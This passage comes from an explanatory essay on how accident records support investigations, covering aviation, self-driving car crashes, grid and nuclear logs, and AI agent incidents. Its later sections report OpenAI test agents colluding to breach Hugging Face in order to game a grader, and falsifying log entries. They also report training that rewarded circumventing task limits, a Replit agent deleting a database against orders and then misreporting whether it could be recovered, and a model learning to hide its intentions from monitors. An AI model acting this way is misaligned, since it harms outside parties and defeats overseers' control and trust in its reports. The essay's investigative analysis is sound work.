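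Supporters have answers to some of these objections. International specifications allow designers to keep the pilots' heads and shoulders out of the picture, which protects privacy but removes evidence of where they were looking. Technical standards for the equipment now exist. In a test that began in 2005, American investigators filmed the cockpit of a small FAA aircraft and used the pictures to derive more than 50 measurements, which matched those of a data recorder. On a small aircraft, one camera might therefore record much of what a more expensive system would. However, the test also revealed weaknesses that the FAA wanted fixed before it would require cameras.

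The TSB closed its file in March 2026 without getting the requirement. It still believed that cameras would substantially improve investigations, but rated the remaining risk as low because investigators have other recorded information. That is reasonable for most accidents, but in the Air France case the other information did not cover the flight director, the part of the automation most likely to have influenced the co-pilot.

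### Two hours or 25

A voice recorder replaces its oldest sound with new sound. Lion Air 610's recorder held two hours and four minutes, which covered the accident flight and its preparation. The previous crew had landed more than seven hours before the crash, so their conversation had been overwritten. After everyone knew what had happened to the aircraft, investigators had to ask that crew what they had noticed and why they had continued their flight. A 25-hour recorder would have kept the whole earlier flight, which had taken off less than ten hours before the crash.

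A short recording loop is a greater problem when the aircraft lands safely, because the recorder keeps running until someone cuts its power. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed the plane and no one died, but nobody stopped the recorder in time, and it overwrote its entire recording of the emergency.

European rules already required 25-hour recorders on new large airliners. The FAA had proposed the same for newly built American aircraft a month before the Alaska accident. In May 2024 Congress passed a law that requires 25-hour recorders on new airliners and gives airlines until 2030 to replace the shorter recorders on existing ones. Until an airline replaces them, a crew or engineer has to remember to save the recording.

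### Why protection comes first

Longer recordings and cameras add to the same fear because they capture more that an employer could use against a pilot. In 2023 the FAA set up a committee to study cockpit cameras, among other technologies. According to the TSB, the committee recognised cameras' value to investigators in its interim report of January 2025. It also considered how the law could limit the images to accident investigation and keep them out of criminal and disciplinary cases. The committee was concerned about what would happen to the images after a crash in a country that does not protect them.

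Canadian law and the international rules for accident investigation already protect cockpit images from disclosure, but resistance to cockpit cameras remains strong. Pilots' unions have good reason to oppose the cameras as long as pilots doubt that these protections will hold after a crash, when relatives, prosecutors and journalists all want to see the recording. Regulators have been unwilling to require them. Staff in other workplaces resist being recorded for similar reasons.

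Fear of discipline can also lead pilots to let a recording be erased. A pilot who expects the airline to search a voice recording for mistakes has a reason not to save it after an incident, and the recorder will overwrite it within two hours. The same fear can discourage staff from filing written reports. Indonesian rules require airlines to have a confidential reporting system as well as a mandatory one, so that staff will report problems that nobody else would discover.

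Protecting evidence can keep it from the people harmed, who may also have a claim to it. A court deciding whether an airline was negligent could learn a lot from a cockpit video that only safety investigators may watch. KNKT and BEA both state that their reports are not meant to assign blame, and KNKT warns that using its report for another purpose could lead to wrong conclusions. But without some protection, the video might not exist. The Lion Air captain's safety report, though incomplete, mentioned the stabiliser moving the wrong way, which his maintenance entry did not. Airlines would probably receive fewer such reports if they punished pilots for what they wrote in them.

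## Investigations of road vehicles and industrial control

Unlike airliners, Uber's self-driving test cars had a camera pointed at the person in charge. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

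### What the software detected in Tempe

The official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the software's log. The software first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | What the software predicted or did |
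|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
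| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

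Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a crash would take braking beyond a set limit, the software held off braking for one second, which gave the operator time to take over and the software time to check that the hazard was real. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms making the car brake violently. In Tempe, a crash was unavoidable within Uber's limits by the time the second had passed, so the software planned only a gentle slowdown, although braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

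The car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph before the collision. The log stored the software's plans as well as the car's speed, and the plans show that the car had begun slowing for a right turn at the next junction. A record of speed alone would suggest that it was braking for the woman. Because of a communication delay, investigators could not tell from the log whether the gentle slowdown had started before the operator took control.

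Uber itself supplied the log. Investigators compared the log's record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. They could not check the classifications this way, but the classifications are credible because they show serious failures by Uber's own software.

### The operator's account

Several records contradicted what the operator told investigators. She said that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the driving software.

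The inward-facing camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. Records from a video service showed that her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

The camera also showed that she was looking down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final time began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds, which covers almost the whole sequence in the table.

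Together, these records make it very likely that she was looking at her phone. None would have been enough alone. A streaming record cannot show whether anyone was watching, and the phone was outside the camera's view. The records do not show whether she lied to the investigators or misremembered, as the pilots in the simulator experiment did.

The forward-facing video was less reliable evidence of what the operator could have seen. It shows the pedestrian emerging from darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look nearly unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, so the test is better evidence of visibility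 than of what an ordinary driver would notice. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### Several causes of one death

The logs showed what the software detected and when it held back the brakes, but they were not enough to determine how to divide responsibility, because any one of several changes would probably have saved the woman's life.

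An attentive operator could have braked. Volvo's standard emergency braking might also have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by a British research centre also found that the standard car could avoid the collision or greatly reduce its speed.

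Investigators used records about the system to extend the inquiry to Uber's management. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. Its cameras could have shown operators using phones, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It recorded only the checks that found a violation, so this operator's clean record did not show that anyone had checked her.

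The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

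### When automation lets go before impact

The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off Uber's software. At 39 mph, a car travels about 35 centimetres in that time. A recorder that stored only who was in control at the moment of collision would have shown a human driving.

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

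Autopilot would also disengage just before impact if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment or the software met a situation it could not handle, so the timing does not show that Tesla designed it to shift blame to drivers. Whatever the cause, the handover came too late for the driver to do much. Autopilot's state at impact is therefore weak evidence of who or what had been driving.

Tesla's logs also recorded whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, which Autopilot used as a sign of attention. Detailed data existed for 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car had detected the driver's hands before impact, and nine of the cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash. Yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. Hand detection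 may therefore have been poor evidence of attention, even if the sensors worked perfectly.

Before closing the investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 211 of these were frontal collisions with something in the car's path, and they killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Investigators could not reach a definite conclusion about 131 of the 956 crashes.

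In another group of 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autopilot's steering without realising it, while Autopilot's cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds after the steering was cancelled. A log of the moment of impact would correctly show that the software was no longer steering, but it could mislead because the driver may have believed that the software still was.

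Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to address NHTSA's concerns about how the system kept drivers attentive. NHTSA concluded that before the recall, Autopilot had combined weak checks on drivers with unusually permissive operation.

The investigation also found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash, including some severe ones. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police. Most other carmakers knew even less, because they relied mainly on customer reports. Comparing crash counts could therefore make a company look more dangerous just because it collected more data, and NHTSA did not rely on such a comparison.

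### The 30-second window

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Disengagement just before a crash therefore does not by itself exempt the crash from reporting. The order covers both systems that a driver must supervise, such as Autopilot, and systems that do all the driving. It also counts failed attempts to switch the automation on as engagement.

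A company must report within five days of learning that such a crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For systems that do all the driving, it must also report any crash after which a vehicle had to be towed, and some crashes that damaged only property. The duty applies even if the company learned of the crash from a lawsuit or a news report, so it cannot wait for the car's own data.

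The order's 30-second window, in which a car at 60 mph travels half a mile, is long enough to include the Tempe crash, last-second disengagements and cases where drivers accidentally turned off automated steering. It will also include some crashes unrelated to the automation. If a driver switches Autopilot off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then crashes after running a red light, the company may have to report it. The order identifies crashes that deserve a closer look, but investigators still have to determine what caused them.

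NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies' reports sometimes labelled supervised systems as fully automated and vice versa. It has been working with the companies to correct these errors.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, leaves the order unchanged and announces plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or of crashes that automation prevented, because this would burden companies. The decision is understandable for a system meant to give early warning of defects, but it means that the reports cannot show how often automation makes driving safer.

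### Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over another Autopilot crash, the parties disputed whether the car's data still existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It struck an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

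The car had sent Tesla a file of video and other data soon after the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file, but their expert recovered a copy from the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding evidence. Tesla admitted handling the data clumsily but denied hiding it. If the computer had not survived, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on Tesla's statement that the file was missing.

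The parties still disputed responsibility after the data was recovered. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed but not its steering. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, while the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have done more to keep him attentive and to react to what was ahead. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

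The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, supported the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million on the figures above. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and includes a brief from business groups on Tesla's side.

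### What car recorders have to store

Most cars store far less than Uber's test vehicle did. Many have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data when it detects a crash. American rules have long required these recorders to keep speed, accelerator position and braking for the last five seconds, along with the force of the crash, seat belt use and airbag deployment. A five-second record of the Tempe crash would have started after the software's first detection. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the period to 20 seconds, which would cover the whole approach in most of the Autopilot crashes. However, the list of required data was written for human drivers and does not include whether an automated system was steering.

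A separate United Nations rule, Regulation 157, requires cars that can keep their lane without supervision to have a *data storage system for automated driving*. Many countries outside the United States apply the regulation. The storage system works more like an audit log than a crash recorder. It records the date and time of events such as when the automated driving system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detected a collision. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

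Of the six events in the gentamicin case, this system records the action well and the output in part. It also records that the car detected a collision, but not who was hurt. It records the time of the request to take over, but not whether the driver noticed it. The largest gaps are the input and the reason. The log need not contain what the sensors detected or how the software classified it, so it could not have been used to discover that Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the woman with the bicycle. It may contain a code for why the automated driving switched off, but not the driver's reason for taking over.

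The times are also coarse, because the regulation requires accuracy only to within a second. This is enough to show whether a person or the car was driving a minute before a crash, but not to separate events like those in Tempe, where the software detected the emergency, waited and sounded its alert, and the operator took control, all within 1.2 seconds.

### Late alarms and unsynchronised clocks

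Nuclear plants and power grids had automatic logs long before cars did, and two accidents exposed weaknesses in those logs. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light on the control panel was designed to go out when the control system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve moved. When it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

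More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. A computer printed a list of them, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the printer ran more than two and a half hours behind events. It also jammed at one point, and some of the information was permanently lost. The printed record therefore came too late to help the operators when they most needed it, and it was incomplete for investigators.

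The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission afterwards required nuclear plants to have a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed. It also required plants to show their most important safety measurements on one display, so that operators would not have to find them among hundreds of alarms.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had stopped working early that afternoon. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour, and they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong while power lines failed.

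The joint American and Canadian task force had to establish the order in which lines and power stations had shut down. It had thousands of timestamped entries from many companies, but some computers had fallen behind and stamped events late, and some clocks had not been set to the national time standard. In the final collapse, equipment shut down within seconds, so even small clock errors mattered. Investigators had to compare entries one by one to work out the sequence. The task force's final report, published eight months after the blackout, concluded that synchronised recorders would have made this much faster, and recommended requiring them. North American reliability standards now require grid operators to keep the clocks on their disturbance recorders within two milliseconds of universal time.

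## Investigations of AI agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the agents wrote out much of their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI stored it. Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

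### The break-in

OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

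Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

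Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later, when staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its response. The two companies compared records and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

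### Matching messages to transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The messages were short strings of abbreviations that made little sense on their own. By finding the agent that wrote a message and the agents that read it, the investigators could work out what the writer was trying to do and what the readers did next.

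They used this method to trace how the attack began. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, one agent came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board for credentials. The next morning, a second agent found and posted working credentials that people had accidentally left on the public internet. Early on 11 July, the second agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. A third agent repeated the technique and posted instructions, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. The second agent's transcript alone would have shown a search for credentials, but the messages connected that search to an earlier request.

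Matching also helped to establish motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. The attack looked like an attempt to steal answers, because the company stored test material and the agents downloaded private datasets. But within hours of the board's creation, agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. According to their chains of thought, they continued because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly.

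The agents wrongly believed that the grader checked how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Without the chains of thought, an investigator would have struggled to explain why agents that had the answers went on to attack another company.

The evidence that this was the main motive is weaker than the evidence that the agents held the mistaken belief. An AI classifier labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 as showing interest in the grader and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' work. It labelled the grader as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' work for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The categories also overlap, because an agent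 might have wanted another agent's work to learn how the grader had marked it.

In one case, the recorded reasoning showed why agents rejected a step they had considered. An agent found email credentials on a machine that the group had taken over, and considered writing to a researcher to request access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent. A second agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and vetoed it. The first agent noted the veto and dropped the plan. A log of outgoing emails would not have shown that the agents had considered this step or why they had rejected it. The explanation is fairly reliable because the messages and both agents' chains of thought agree.

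The hint experiments showed that even a clearly stated motive may be incomplete. A causal test would be to rerun the agents, this time telling them how the grader worked, and see whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Checking for missing records

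On the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, but the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 by searching more thoroughly. It then repeated the test on a sample of about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

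The investigators warned in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found through a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They drew another random sample of 100 messages, and this time they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained.

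The larger set of transcripts changed the investigators' findings. They had assumed that a word in many messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of one of the leading agents. They also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

Even in the larger set, most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers occasionally reset and erased recent work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had found messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

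The copy of the board might also have been altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator access to the package store. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had tried to delete or edit messages but none that had succeeded, and thought the copy was unlikely to have changed much.

The agents do not seem to have manipulated their chains of thought in this way. A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to manipulate its reasoning to deceive the grader, although a grader that read the whole transcript would have seen that reasoning. In this incident, the chains of thought may therefore be better evidence of what some agents were doing than the recorded actions are. Investigators cannot count on this in future, because an agent that knew people would read its reasoning might try to disguise it.

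### Estimated times and AI analysts

The blackout task force had to correct timestamps from clocks that disagreed, whereas Wijk and colleagues had no timestamps for individual actions, only an approximate start and end time for each transcript. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, such as when it checked the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that each step took the same amount of time.

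The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. This test overstates the method's accuracy because the known times tended to be close together. Where they were sparse, the estimates could be much worse, and the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times. Ten were within seconds of times that agents had seen, and the estimates for the other ten were within a few minutes. The method is accurate enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but not to tell which of two agents found something first if they found it a minute apart.

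Three investigators could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to find some of these errors, and they expect that others remain.

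The AI analysts also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them deliberately, though they noticed no case of this.

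These weaknesses matter most for claims that something rarely happened. A search of every transcript found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If the AI analysts overlooked some cases, the true number that considered it is higher. A quotation is easier to trust because a person can read it in context. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems exceeded its task, then continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

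### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's report covers a longer period and has more technical detail. It lists events to the minute from April to July, and its times for the main steps of the attack closely match Wijk and colleagues' estimates. The agreement is reassuring, but the reports are not fully independent because OpenAI supplied the transcripts for the outside investigation and drew on its findings.

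The recorded time of an event can depend on how the event is defined. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt package store to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They also say that the agent that started the board had discovered how to write entries there about seven hours before it posted its first message, so OpenAI may have counted a test entry as the first message.

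The reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online and attacked Hugging Face to get them. The classifier's results partly support both versions, since most of the agents showed interest in both solutions and the grader. But OpenAI's explanation does not account for agents that already had their flags, so the outside investigators' version is more convincing for those.

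The accounts also disagree about the falsified entries. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one Wijk and colleagues received. An investigator could settle this by comparing the two versions of an affected transcript.

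OpenAI's report is the only one to examine how training contributed. Its researchers reviewed stored runs and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around the limits of a task. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program was rewarded for finding a way to copy it. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during one of the training runs for the main model. This is a plausible explanation for the agents' behaviour in July, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it.

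OpenAI also ran new experiments after the incident. In preliminary results, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This comparison is closer to a causal test than anything in the transcripts. It suggests that these instructions and software would have made the attack much less likely, but it cannot show which agents would have refrained from attacking in July.

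### Who controlled the outside investigation

OpenAI had considerable control over what Wijk and colleagues could investigate and publish. It set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI asked the investigators to add one of these, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

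METR has reason to avoid offending AI companies because it needs their cooperation. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they say so in the report, and they often describe in general terms what is missing. They also note that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, including the transcripts that revealed the gaps in the earlier set.

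This statement answers the concern about redactions well, because the investigators could have refused to make it if OpenAI had removed something that undermined a conclusion. The limits on scope are a more serious problem, because no such statement can make up for a question that nobody was allowed to investigate. The most important exclusion concerns OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues explain in detail why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of whether its staff should have stopped the agents beforehand.

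### Warning signs and hindsight

OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security tool's alert to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses removed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by the next day.

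OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The phrase implies that the signals were hard to interpret at the time, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias give some reason to accept this. A reader who knows about the Hugging Face incident will easily pick out the alert of 27 June, but the staff on call may have seen it among many others that led to no incident.

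On 27 June the responders identified the message board and the route into the network. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board, or the significance of the agents' communication, when they dealt with the compromise on 5 and 6 July. Information that some staff already had apparently did not reach the people who needed it, which is a fault whether or not anyone could have foreseen an attack on another company.

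To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need the alert itself, the responders' notes, the reason the on-call staff gave for letting the test continue, and a record of whom they told. To judge the decision to resume testing, she would need the approval of 7 July and whatever the approvers had read about the earlier events. OpenAI's report summarises what staff saw and did but does not reproduce any of these records or explain the advice not to stop the test.

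The investigator could also count similar alerts. If the security tool had raised hundreds of alerts about test agents that month and nearly all were harmless, letting the test continue would look more reasonable. Boeing's records of other stick-shaker flights allowed this kind of comparison for the Lion Air captain's decision. The investigator could also give the original notes to experienced responders who had not heard about the attack and ask whether they would have stopped the test. If most would have let it run, the warning sign was clear only in hindsight.

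OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff on call in June had received one and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

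### Old runs and later explanations

Stored transcripts can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed stored evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three outside organisations in tests going back to April. OpenAI's review of its stored runs uncovered unauthorised communication between agents during training. Both reviews took place after the events but used records made at the time. A company that deleted its transcripts after scoring each test would have to rely on the victims' logs.

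An agent's later explanation is a much poorer source than a record made at the time. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. When he asked, it told him that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version, but he tried this and recovered the data.

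The agent also told Lemkin that it had panicked, and news reports repeated this as though it explained the deletion. This claim was harder to disprove than the one about recovery because it described no event that a log could record. A language model that reads an angry message about a deleted database may write the sort of apology a person would. To find out why the agent deleted the data, an investigator would start with what it had read and written just before the deletion, and could then rerun the agent from that point with different instructions.

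### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for investigating AI agent incidents, based partly on how aviation investigators classify human error. It divides the causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent understood its situation, made decisions or carried them out.

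The Hugging Face attack had causes of all three kinds. Training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and a shared package store, and the agents had misunderstood the grader. An investigator who stopped at the misunderstanding might recommend only clearer instructions, which would leave the other two causes in place.

Each group of causes calls for different evidence. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack such material because companies report to them voluntarily and withhold sensitive details, such as chains of thought. The paper therefore separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and hand over if investigators ask. It also cites research in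 which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions. Investigators therefore need to know how the company trained the model before deciding how far to trust its chains of thought.

According to the METR and Redwood investigation, investigators also need an exact time for every action and a simple rule for selecting transcripts, so that they can test whether any are missing. They need to talk to the staff who built the datasets and have enough time to check AI analysts' findings. Wijk and colleagues also think it very valuable for companies to bring in outsiders while internal inquiries are still under way.

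METR had earlier published a list of questions for investigators to ask after such an incident, and the agreement with OpenAI left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need transcripts from other tests to answer the first question and training records to answer the second. To answer the third, they would need to run the model again, which is still possible if OpenAI allows it, because the company has kept the model in restricted storage.

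## Surveys, legal duties and engineering tests of record-keeping

Outside investigators could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had stored its agents' transcripts. Many other organisations keep automatic records, usually for everyday purposes such as finding bugs. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. The system recorded information automatically in 87 per cent of their organisations, and 47 per cent kept some records by hand. The manual records most often covered the system's design and later changes to it, which a log of its activity would not include.

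### How recording changes the work

The researchers used the survey to look for signs of *accountability capture*, their term for the way record-keeping reshapes the work it records. To record work, an organisation has to divide it into steps that a computer can store, which may mean changing how people do it. Employees then adapt to the record, and managers may adjust it in response.

One example in the paper is office attendance. Some employers count how often staff tap their badges at the door, so some employees tap in, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

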